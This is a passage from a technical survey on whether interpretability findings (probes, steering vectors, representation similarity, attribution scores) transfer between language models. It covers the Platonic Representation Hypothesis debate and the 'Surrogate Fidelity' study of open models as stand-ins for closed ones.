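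Each of these pairs shares a developer and a tokenizer. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, report that affine maps can preserve the effect of steering vectors moved from small models to large ones. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, moved directions associated with harmful tool use from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70B version, using a map fitted only on harmless requests. They cite Oozeer and colleagues (2025) as an earlier use of learned maps to transfer safety interventions.

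### Reading and steering between families

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested whether probes and steering vectors transfer between models from different developers. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on neutral text, then used them to transfer probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. Because the maps were fitted without examples of either concept, a transfer could work only if the two models already represented the concept in corresponding directions.

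Each transferred probe was scored by dividing its above-chance performance by that of the receiving model's own probe. For example, if the model's own probe scores 0.90, the transferred one scores 0.84 and guessing scores 0.50 (invented numbers), the result is 0.34/0.40, or 85%. The real results were between 81% and 91%.

Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker had set thresholds in advance for calling a direction strongly or weakly shared, and nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by those thresholds. The tendency is consistent, though its size is uncertain, and it is plausible because within each of the three models the direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best changed the model's behaviour. A researcher who finds that a truthfulness probe transfers from Llama to Gemma shouldn't assume that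 a steering vector will transfer equally well.

### Translation without paired text

All these maps need both models' activations on the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed that requirement for embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Their method, vec2vec, learns from a million vectors from each model, computed on different texts:

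1. Small networks convert both models' vectors into a shared space and back out into either model's format.
2. Other networks try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
3. Further penalties require that a vector survive a round trip, and that texts keep their similarities to one another.

Jha and colleagues then translated each vector and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates belonged to the same text. Across 20 combinations of five models, it did 82% to 100% of the time. In six of these combinations, however, the nearest candidate was correct at least 99% of the time even without translation. Those six involve only models built on BERT, an older language model, and these models probably inherited similar coordinates from it. The evidence that translation works therefore comes from the other 14 combinations, where it raised accuracy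 from no better than chance to between 82% and 100%.

The method did much worse on medical records, which differ from the search queries and encyclopedia passages it was trained on. Between the models GTR and E5, accuracy fell from 84% to 1%, while the average cosine similarity between translated and correct vectors hardly changed (0.83 and 0.82). A high cosine doesn't help identify the correct record if the wrong records are equally close. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

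This result concerns the final outputs of embedding models, most of which have 109 to 278 million parameters. It is good evidence that such models arrange texts in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the layers inside a chatbot would be as easy to translate.

### The obstacle for closed models

Fitting a rotation or a linear map requires activations from both models, and using a transferred steering vector means changing the second model's activations while it runs. Outsiders can do neither with Claude or the closed GPT and Gemini models. Vec2vec doesn't require paired text, but it still needs a large collection of vectors from each model. Someone who obtained a database of vectors from a closed embedding model could translate them, and Jha and colleagues warn that this would expose private documents. Translating those vectors would not give access to a closed chatbot's residual stream.

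Bonás and colleagues also had to use the larger model itself to choose the layer and strength of the intervention. A developer could do all this for its own closed model, since it can download open models such as Llama or Qwen, and could then publish how well features found by outsiders transfer to it.

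## The claim that larger models converge on one representation of the world

Rotations and other linear maps can carry many features from one model to another, which suggests that separately trained models arrange their activations in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim that this similarity grows as models become more capable, and that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on images instead of text are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to images and sentences.

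If the claim is right, the representations in Llama and Qwen should grow more alike with each generation, and those in the largest closed models should be among the most alike. But most of the evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing language models with vision models instead of with each other.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect larger models to converge on one representation. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and predicting text from the whole internet amounts to a great many tasks. A larger model can also express more candidate solutions, so two large models are more likely than two small ones to find the best solution, if there is one. Finally, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which should stop a large model from using its spare capacity on an elaborate solution that other models don't share.

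They also prove convergence for an idealised world. The proof concerns contrastive learners, networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Up to a constant, such a learner gives observations a and b a similarity of

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4. This value depends on the events, not on whether the learner saw photographs or read captions, so both kinds of learner end up with the same table of similarities.

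The proof requires every photograph and caption to capture its event completely. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs and captions don't, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof also doesn't cover next-token prediction, which is mainly how GPT and Llama learn.

### Two measures of agreement

Both measures in this dispute compare how two models arrange the same items. The first, mutual nearest neighbours, uses only the identities of nearby items. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the k items nearest to item i in models A and B, then for n items

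score = (1/n) × the sum over all items of |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2, in which each model places the items along a line:

| Item | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 5 | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | cat, wolf | wolf, cat | 2 |
| Wolf | 3 | 0 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
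| Car | 10 | 9 | bus, wolf | cat, dog | 0 |
| Bus | 12 | 30 | car, wolf | car, cat | 1 |

The models share 6 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.6. That is barely above chance, because random lists would share a fraction k/(n − 1), or 0.5, of their neighbours on average.

The second measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Bali and colleagues used to compare residual streams. It takes every pair of items into account. After subtracting each model's average vector, researchers compute the inner product of every two items' vectors, which gives a table K for model A and a table L for model B. Then

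CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means the two tables are proportional. In the example, CKA is 0.65. Moving the bus in model B from 30 to 300 doesn't change any item's nearest neighbours, so the first score stays at 0.6, but CKA falls to 0.50.

### Language models and vision models

Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the images' captions through language models. They averaged each language model's vectors over the tokens of a caption. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, using k = 10, and reported the highest score.

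Agreement between language and vision models was higher when the language model predicted text better and when the vision model was better. But the scores reached only about 0.16, meaning the two models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Chance for a single pair of layers is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong. More detailed captions raised the score, as expected if captions leave out much of what a picture shows.

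"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that an initial test with CKA found only a very weak trend toward alignment, even among models of the same kind. It argues that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter exactly how far apart two models place an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but it means the main evidence for a shared model of reality comes from a measure that ignores most distances.

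Factors other than size also raise the score. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports 0.184 for a text encoder with 109 million parameters, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times larger. The small encoder is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns to predict representations instead of tokens. It was also trained on text that accompanied 940 million web images, so its training data may explain part of its lead.

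### Agreement by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that large models can score as more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width, because the chance level of CKA grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, and some models in this comparison had eight times as many dimensions as there were items. The chance level of mutual nearest neighbours depends only on the number of neighbours (k) and the number of items (n).

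The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of many random scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation baseline:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers, and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer, recompute all the pairs, and again keep the highest score.
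3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 200.
4. Set a threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores, with the real score included among them.
5. Compute (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), and replace any negative result with 0.

For instance, a real score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25 (invented numbers) give 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' images and captions. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by mutual nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives most weight to nearby items showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agreed on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

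Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It follows from the Platonic hypothesis but is weaker.

### Larger sets of images

Even the agreement on neighbours depends on how many items are compared. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million image–caption pairs, and the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models became much weaker.

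*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the fall in scores on larger sets to the test requiring finer distinctions. The ten photographs nearest to one of a beagle might be of other dogs in a set of a thousand, but all of beagles on grass in a set of a million. A caption may not contain enough detail to pick out the same ten from the larger set.

Shi and colleagues measured agreement between models on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. As the sets grew, the median score for vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so agreement rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. Pairs of Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds kept nearly the same score at every size. Two seeds of one language model therefore agree about as well on fine distinctions as on coarse ones, unlike a language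 model and a vision model.

### Structure without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links the two trees share. In the five-item example, both trees contain cat–dog, dog–wolf and car–bus. The fourth link is wolf–car in A and cat–car in B, so the overlap is 3/4.

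After calibration, tree overlap rose with capability much as mutual nearest neighbours did. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You et al. then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed. At one setting, a 10% difference in length reduced a link's credit to 39%, and the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. Stricter settings also flattened the rise with capability. They conclude that models converge on structure at both scales and much less on distances, which contradicts the view that only local neighbourhoods converge.

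Shi and colleagues dispute the evidence from minimum spanning trees. Such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared. In the five-item example, they make up all three shared links. Tree overlap may therefore mostly measure the same thing as the local measure.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because nearest-neighbour links make up 84% to 85% of each tree. By these figures, the remaining links were shared roughly three quarters as often. Shi et al. found that the remaining links recurred more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but could not establish that this overlap grows with model size. You et al. have good evidence for some shared structure beyond nearest neighbours, but much weaker evidence that it is converging.

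### The choice of layers

Shi and colleagues also question whether global similarity really stops rising. The chance level of CKA for one pair of layers is

√(pA × pB) / (n − 1)

where p is the effective number of dimensions along which a layer's activations vary. With 1,024 items and 100 effective dimensions in each layer, this is about 0.10. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the threshold follows the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers that produced the real score.

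In an invented example, a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.36 with a threshold of 0.25. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.15, so the larger model ranks lower after calibration. The table gives the rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
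| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Their own results complicate this explanation. For LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the highest score also reversed the trend, contrary to their prediction. The comparison included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to rule out chance.

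The trends also depend on clipping extreme activations before comparing models, as both Huh and colleagues and Shi and colleagues did. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, Shi and colleagues found a size trend of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual nearest neighbours with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. This is a problem for everyone in the dispute, because even the neighbour trend that Gröger and colleagues consider robust reversed.

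### Shared attributes as an explanation

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why models might share neighbours but not distances. In their account, a model represents each item as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes. An item's attributes don't depend on the model, so all good models represent the same ones, but the directions and their strengths vary from model to model.

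For example, a dog and a wolf share the attribute "canine", and neither shares anything with a car. If different attributes have perpendicular directions, and the strength of "canine" is 0.8 in one model and 0.5 in another, the similarity of dog and wolf is 0.64 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Both models still place the dog closer to the wolf than to the car.

Bangachev and colleagues report that the codes produced by sparse autoencoders typically agree more between models than the raw activations do. This supports comparing models by their features, although Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that the match would vary with the autoencoders' random seeds. Models also agree more on common English words than on rare ones, which fits the idea that scarce data makes representations noisier.

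Bangachev and colleagues disagree with Gröger and colleagues about the effect of width. They argue that wider models have room for attribute directions closer to perpendicular, so attributes interfere less and the models really become more similar. They doubt that calculations about random numbers apply to real activations, which are highly structured. But the permutation baseline shuffles real activations, so it doesn't depend on those calculations. Width could raise both real agreement and agreement by chance.

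None of these measures can show that a representation shared across models represents reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about. The fur and dog detectors in vision models raised a similar problem.

### From representations to circuits

If models do converge on which inputs they represent as similar, researchers could expect a larger model to draw many of the same distinctions as the models they have studied, though its circuits could still differ. Such convergence would also help explain why vec2vec can translate between embedding models without paired texts.

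Networks with matching representations can still compute differently, as the clock and pizza methods for modular addition show. If a clock network and a pizza network use circles of the same frequency, every number has the same neighbours at the same relative distances in each, and the embeddings would score perfectly on both measures. Yet the two networks combine those embeddings differently and produce different logits.

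Models can also produce the same outputs from representations with different distances. If a model multiplies its representation by output weights, stretching the representation and adjusting the weights to compensate changes the distances but not the outputs. Shi and colleagues tested this in small linear networks trained to reconstruct their inputs. Without weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, none of the 48 pairs of runs matched in neighbours or distances within the set tolerances, regardless of the amount of training data. With weight decay and at least 4,096 training examples, the runs matched reliably. These networks are far simpler than language models, but Bali and colleagues likewise found that AdamW, which applies weight decay, made attention heads more stable across seeds in deeper models.

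The similarity measure also misses much of what a circuit does. Huh and colleagues found no strong agreement when they used only a caption's last token instead of the average over all its tokens. Averaging discards which token position holds each piece of information, and circuits depend on those positions. It could hide the "off by one" difference between Mamba and a transformer, for example.

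## Llama and Qwen as stand-ins for GPT and Gemini

Outsiders can't read the activations of GPT or Gemini, but some companies' programming interfaces (APIs) return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which reveal a little about the model's internals. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses these log-probabilities to measure how well open models explain closed ones. The researchers, who work at Meta, presented the study at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference and have since made revisions that undercut its original main finding.

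### What two log-probabilities reveal

A token's logit is the product of the final residual-stream vector z and that token's column u in the unembedding matrix. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so

log P(token) = z · u − C

where C is the logarithm of that total. C depends on the whole vocabulary, so nobody can calculate it from a handful of log-probabilities. But it is the same for every token, and it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

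log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u_true − u_false)

This difference is the log-odds. Take an invented model with three tokens and z = (2, 1):

| Token | u | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | (2, 1) | 5 | 86.7% | −0.14 |
| false | (1, 1) | 3 | 11.7% | −2.14 |
| maybe | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.6% | −4.14 |

The log-odds are −0.14 − (−2.14) = 2, which is also z · (1, 0). If "maybe" had a logit of 6 instead of 1, the probability of "true" would fall to 26% and the first two log-probabilities to −1.35 and −3.35, but the log-odds would still be 2.

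An outsider can therefore learn how far z extends along one direction, without knowing what that direction is. This is one number from a vector with thousands of dimensions. The identity is also exact only for single tokens. Chlenski and colleagues sum the probabilities of nine variants of each answer, such as "true" and "True", but found that this made little difference.

The same method works for changes to the prompt. Suppose deleting one sentence moves z from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1). The log-odds fall from 2 to 0.5, so the sentence has an attribution of 1.5. Attribution depends on the direction z moves as well as the distance, so if deleting another sentence moves z from (2, 1) to (2, 4), that sentence has an attribution of 0, even though z moves twice as far.

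### Four kinds of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues compare a surrogate, the open model under study, with a target at four levels:

| Level | What they compare | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Both models' log-odds on the same prompts | Log-probabilities |
| Attribution | The change in both models' log-odds after deleting the same sentence or word | Log-probabilities |
| Mechanism | An internal signal, such as attention to each sentence, in both models | Both models' internals |
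| Cross-level | The surrogate's internal signal and the target's attributions | The surrogate's internals and the target's log-probabilities |

The score at each level is r², the square of the correlation. An r² of 0.40 means a straight line fitted to the surrogate's values accounts for 40% of the variance in the target's. The line can have any slope, so r² can be high even if the models' log-odds are on different scales, as they are for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B.

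The researchers ran five of the study's eleven models themselves: Llama-3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used the other six only through an API. Three of those six are closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), and the other three are larger Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. So half of the 30 pairs that the study labels "open–closed" don't include a closed model.

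The main benchmark is BoolQ, which pairs Wikipedia passages with yes-or-no questions. Chlenski and colleagues had the models answer "true" or "false" to the 3,270 questions in its validation set. The table gives the median r² from the revised version.

| Pairs of models | Prediction | Attribution, deleting sentences | Attribution, deleting single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.168 |
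| The 30 "open–closed" pairs | 0.669 | 0.404 | 0.130 |

On the sample used for single words, prediction agreement across all pairs was 0.719, so the finer test lowered only the attribution score.

An open model explained another open model about as well as it explained a hosted one, with a median of 0.399 for attribution. Closed models don't seem unusually different inside, at least on this task. Using an open model as a stand-in is difficult because any two models differ this much.

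An r² of 0.404 is hard to judge without knowing what scores chance and a perfect match would produce. To estimate the chance score, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, on prompts where each model's answer was the same. The shuffled r² across all pairs was 0.175, mostly because deleting the question moves any model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage alone, the shuffled r² was 0.017, compared with a real score of 0.404 for all pairs and 0.365 for the open–closed ones. The models therefore respond to the content of the sentences in partly similar ways.

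Each model was run five more times to estimate the upper limit on agreement. The attributions from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 varied slightly, with correlations of about 0.95 between runs, while those from the open models were identical every time. Correcting for this noise raised the overall median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so variation between runs explains little of the disagreement between models.

### Holding the correct answer fixed

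The workshop version's abstract concludes that "models that agree on what the answer is often disagree on why." That conclusion is based largely on the gap between the prediction and attribution scores, but the revised version shows that the gap comes mostly from how the prediction score works.

BoolQ mixes questions whose answer is "true" with questions whose answer is "false". Consider two invented models that get six questions right:

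| Correct answer | Model A's log-odds | Model B's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| True | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 4, 7 |
| False | −5, −6, −7 | −7, −4, −7 |

Across all six questions, r² is 0.93, because both models give positive log-odds to the first three and negative log-odds to the others. Among the three "true" questions, r² is 0. The high r² shows only that both models answer correctly, and it would be high for almost any two competent models.

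Attributions don't get the same boost, because they are differences between two log-odds on the same question. Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both scores on questions with the same correct answer:

| Questions | Prediction | Attribution | Pairs with higher prediction score (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
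| Answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
| Answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

When both models are right, they agree more on which sentences matter than on how confident to be. The original headline stated the opposite.

The reversal isn't a fair comparison either. Log-odds vary less among questions that both models answer correctly in the same way, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. The revised version acknowledges that the two scores aren't on a common scale. The attribution score itself still holds. An open model's attributions typically account for about 40% of the variance in a hosted model's, whatever the prediction score.

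The abstract on ICML's site for *Surrogate Fidelity* also calls agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for carrying over mechanistic findings. If agreement on predictions means similar confidence, the last two rows of the table make "necessary" doubtful, because they show that two models can differ considerably in confidence and still rely on many of the same sentences.

The prediction score is still a way to choose between surrogates with little compute. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with the attribution score was 0.94. Some of that correlation may come from the smallest Qwen model, which appears in ten of the pairs and, in the workshop version, agreed poorly with every other model on both measures.

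### Attention matches between models but predicts little

For the other two levels, Chlenski and colleagues measured three signals inside the open models. The first is the last token's attention to each segment of the prompt, averaged over every head and layer. The second, magnitude, is how far z moves when the segment is deleted. The third, alignment, is how closely that movement lines up with the log-odds direction.

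| Signal in the surrogate | r² with the same signal in another open model | r² with another model's attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | About 0.90 | 0.005 or less |
| Magnitude | 0.843 | 0.108 |
| Alignment | 0.201 | 0.257 |

Qwen and Llama have very similar attention patterns on these passages, but where Qwen attends is nearly useless for predicting how GPT-4o's answer will change when a sentence is deleted. Attention and magnitude require full access to a model and agree well across models but reveal little about what causes the answer, while deleting text does reveal causes and requires only an API. Chlenski and colleagues call this the "access–validity inversion".

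Part of this is true by definition. The test of whether a signal reveals causes is how well it predicts the effect of deleting text, so no other method could have beaten deletion.

The result for attention is also less surprising given that attention is never negative, while an attribution can be positive or negative. A sentence that supports "true" and one that supports "false" can both get a lot of attention, so the amount of attention doesn't show which answer a sentence supports. When the researchers ignored the sign and considered only the size of each effect, attention explained 20% of the variance over all segments and 12% to 14% over passage sentences. Longer sentences get more attention, and correcting for length reduced the figure for passage sentences to between 9% and 11%.

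Most of the case against magnitude no longer holds. The ICML abstract lists it alongside attention as a weak predictor, but the revised version traces the low score to segments of the system prompt, the instructions that precede the passage. Deleting an instruction changes z a lot but hardly changes the answer. On passage sentences alone, magnitude is a useful signal that can be measured inside an open model. The surrogate's magnitude explained 42.5% of the variance in the size of another model's attributions, and 39.8% after correcting for length.

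Excluding the instructions also lowered agreement on magnitude between open models from 0.843 to 0.599, because much of the original agreement came from every model reacting strongly to missing instructions.

The workshop version attributed low attribution agreement to models agreeing on how far a deletion moves z but not on its direction relative to the answer (its alignment). It also questioned the idea that representations converge, suggesting that models' internal representations diverge while their outputs converge. The revised version drops the explanation for low attribution agreement. On passage sentences, the open models' attributions agreed at 0.394 and their alignment at only 0.137, so poor agreement on alignment doesn't by itself prevent agreement on attributions.

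The more serious limitation is that average attention is a poor substitute for a mechanism. Averaging all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, for example, would have hidden the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Chlenski and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether a circuit, a sparse-autoencoder feature or a steering vector found in Qwen also exists in GPT-4o. A low cross-level score for attention is therefore evidence against using attention maps as explanations, which other researchers had already criticised, but much weaker evidence that circuits don't transfer between models.

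### When an open model picks the right sentence

An average over thousands of questions can hide cases where a surrogate works well. In the revised version, Chlenski and colleagues look for those cases using only the surrogate. They define the support for an answer as the largest drop in the model's preference for that answer from deleting any one sentence of the passage. For example, if a model has log-odds of 4 in favour of "true" and deleting the most important sentence reduces them to 1, the support is 3. If the log-odds are −4, which favours "false", and the deletion raises them to −1, the support is also 3.

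They ranked the questions by Qwen2.5-14B's support and compared the top third with the rest. The table shows how often the most important passage sentence for Qwen was also the most important one for the target model.

| Target | Top third | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83% | 46% |

Picking a sentence at random would have matched 29% of the time in the top third. Results were similar for the three hosted Llama models (81% to 86%, against 50% to 53%) and with Llama-3.1-8B as the surrogate. Pairs of hosted models agreed on 78% of the top third, so on these questions Qwen was about as good a guide to a closed model as another closed model.

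Some of this success is possible without a language model. The sentence that shares the most words with the question was also GPT-4o's top sentence 63% of the time. But Qwen's attributions are a better guide to how strongly each sentence counts. Within a passage, their size explained 61% of the variance in the size of GPT-4o's attributions, compared with 26% for the number of shared words.

Qwen's confidence predicted whether it would match the targets' top sentence less well than support did. Qwen matched that sentence slightly less often on the third of questions where it was most confident than on the rest. A model can be confident without relying on any one sentence, for instance when two sentences state the same fact.

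The method works mainly for answers that the passage states outright. The surrogate answered "true" to between 82% and 86% of the questions in the top third. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage doesn't mention, so there is no sentence to delete. Among Qwen's "false" answers, the match in the top third was only 53% to 68%.

Qwen is also a poor stand-in when the hosted model makes a mistake that Qwen doesn't, and mistakes are what an auditor would most want to explain. When both models gave the same wrong answer, they had the same top sentence on 66% to 80% of the questions in Qwen's top third. When the hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the figure was 40% to 49%, no better than outside the top third. An open model can help explain a closed model's mistakes only if it makes the same ones, so a researcher has to query both to check.

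### Other tasks, other prompts and model size

The revised version covers three more benchmarks. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two options fills a blank in a sentence. In ANLI, it judges whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the three rounds contain questions written to be increasingly hard for models. RACE is a reading test with four possible answers per question.

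Four answers form six pairs, so each question has six log-odds. Chlenski and colleagues use the RV coefficient to compare these sets of numbers. It is mathematically the same as the version of CKA described earlier, and it reduces to r² when each question has only one number. RV values tend to be higher than r², so the last two rows of the table can't be compared directly with the first two.

| Benchmark | Measure | Prediction, open–closed | Attribution, open–closed |
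|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | r² | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| WinoGrande | r² | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| ANLI, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | RV | 0.457 / 0.410 / 0.475 | 0.239 / 0.203 / 0.223 |
| RACE | RV | 0.751 | 0.314 |

BoolQ was evidently a favourable case, since on WinoGrande an open model's attributions explained only about an eighth of the variance in a hosted model's. The hardest round of ANLI didn't have the lowest scores, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences.

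The RACE figures deserve particular caution because the order of the prediction and attribution scores reversed between versions of the paper. Across all pairs, the workshop version reported 0.462 for prediction and 0.524 for attribution, while the revised version reports 0.791 and 0.334. This suggests that the scores depend heavily on how the researchers calculate them.

Chlenski and colleagues also tried changing a model's instructions instead of the evidence. They used an automatic method to write ten alternative system prompts and tested them on 400 ANLI questions. The new prompts made models' predictions more similar, raising the average r² from 0.385 to 0.480. But a prompt's effect on one model's log-odds barely matched its effect on another's, with an average r² of 0.092. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which scored 0.84 for similarity of predictions under these prompts, scored only 0.095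 for similarity of effects. A system prompt optimised for one model also lowered other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Testing a safety instruction on Llama therefore gives little reason to assume that it will change GPT's answers on the same questions.

Belonging to the same family helped a little on BoolQ, where the median attribution score was 0.489 within families and 0.439 between them, but on WinoGrande the order was reversed. Only three open–closed pairs share a family, and all three compare Llama-3.1-8B with a larger Llama. The study therefore can't show whether a small open model from OpenAI or Google would explain that company's closed models better than Qwen does.

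The effect of size is clearest for the smallest model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which was a poor surrogate for every other model. The workshop version also claims that a small model is a far worse surrogate for a large one than the reverse. It divides the error between two models' log-odds by the spread of the target's, and reports 15.2 for predicting the 14-billion-parameter Qwen from the smallest one but about 1.0 for the opposite direction. The error is the same in both directions, so these figures imply that the smallest model's log-odds vary about fifteen times as widely as the largest one's. That is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that larger Qwen models separate true from false answers more widely, and the two directions may have been swapped. Either way, the measure penalises differences in scale, which r² ignores.

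### Limits set by the interface

All of this depends on companies choosing to release log-probabilities. The study leaves out Claude and the GPT-5 family because neither provides them. Its three truly closed targets are older models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small, inexpensive one. The study's results don't apply directly to the models whose internals outsiders most want to understand.

Even the companies that release log-probabilities don't let users choose which tokens to get them for. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* reports that no closed model is known to have offered this, or a full list of probabilities, since the original GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1, and that none is known to provide internal states.

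According to that 2026 paper, companies also don't explain how they calculate the probabilities they do release, and identical requests can return different values.

The hosted models in the Meta study returned log-probabilities for only the 19 most likely first tokens. When a model is almost certain of "true", every variant of "false" can drop off that list, and then the log-odds can't be calculated. This affected 0.2% to 9.4% of BoolQ scores and 13.5% to 51% of ANLI scores, depending on the hosted model.

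Chlenski and colleagues leave these cases out for BoolQ and WinoGrande, so their results there exclude the prompts on which hosted models are most confident. When they instead filled the gaps on BoolQ with an extreme value, the open–closed attribution score fell from 0.404 to 0.165. They reasonably call this drop an artefact, since the 15% of GPT-4.1 segments with filled-in values accounted for 81% of the variance. But they had to fill the gaps the same way on ANLI and RACE, so those scores are less reliable. An interface that let users request the log-probability of any token would remove the problem.

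A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five repeat runs, yet its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier. An auditor who has validated a surrogate might need to check it again a few months later.

The log-odds method suits tasks where the first token is the answer. It doesn't extend easily to essays, computer programs or long chains of reasoning, because no single pair of tokens represents the whole result. Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended text, which makes up most real use, would need a different score.

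### Other attempts to use open models as proxies

*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) used open models to estimate how confident GPT-4 and an early version of Claude were in their answers. The open models' probabilities gave better estimates than asking the closed models to state their confidence in words, and combining signals from different models improved the estimates further. Neither closed model exposed its probabilities, so nobody could compare the estimates with the models' own values. Prediction scores are low on BoolQ questions that both models answer correctly, so such estimates may work better for separating right answers from wrong ones than for ranking the right ones.

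*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2026) uses cheap models to explain the outputs of expensive ones, and claims over 90% fidelity at 9.5% of the cost of explaining the expensive model directly. That fidelity figure isn't comparable with the Meta study's r² of 0.40, partly because the method first checks statistically that the two models behave alike near the input in question. The explanations helped shorten prompts and remove poisoned examples, but neither task requires the two models to share a circuit.

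## Findings on Claude that outsiders have tried to repeat on open models

Anthropic can record and change any activation inside Claude, and it publishes some of its findings. Outside researchers cannot rerun those experiments on Claude, but they can test whether the findings hold in open models. They have done this for two-digit addition, rhyming couplets and a model's ability to detect changes to its own activations.

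### Attribution graphs

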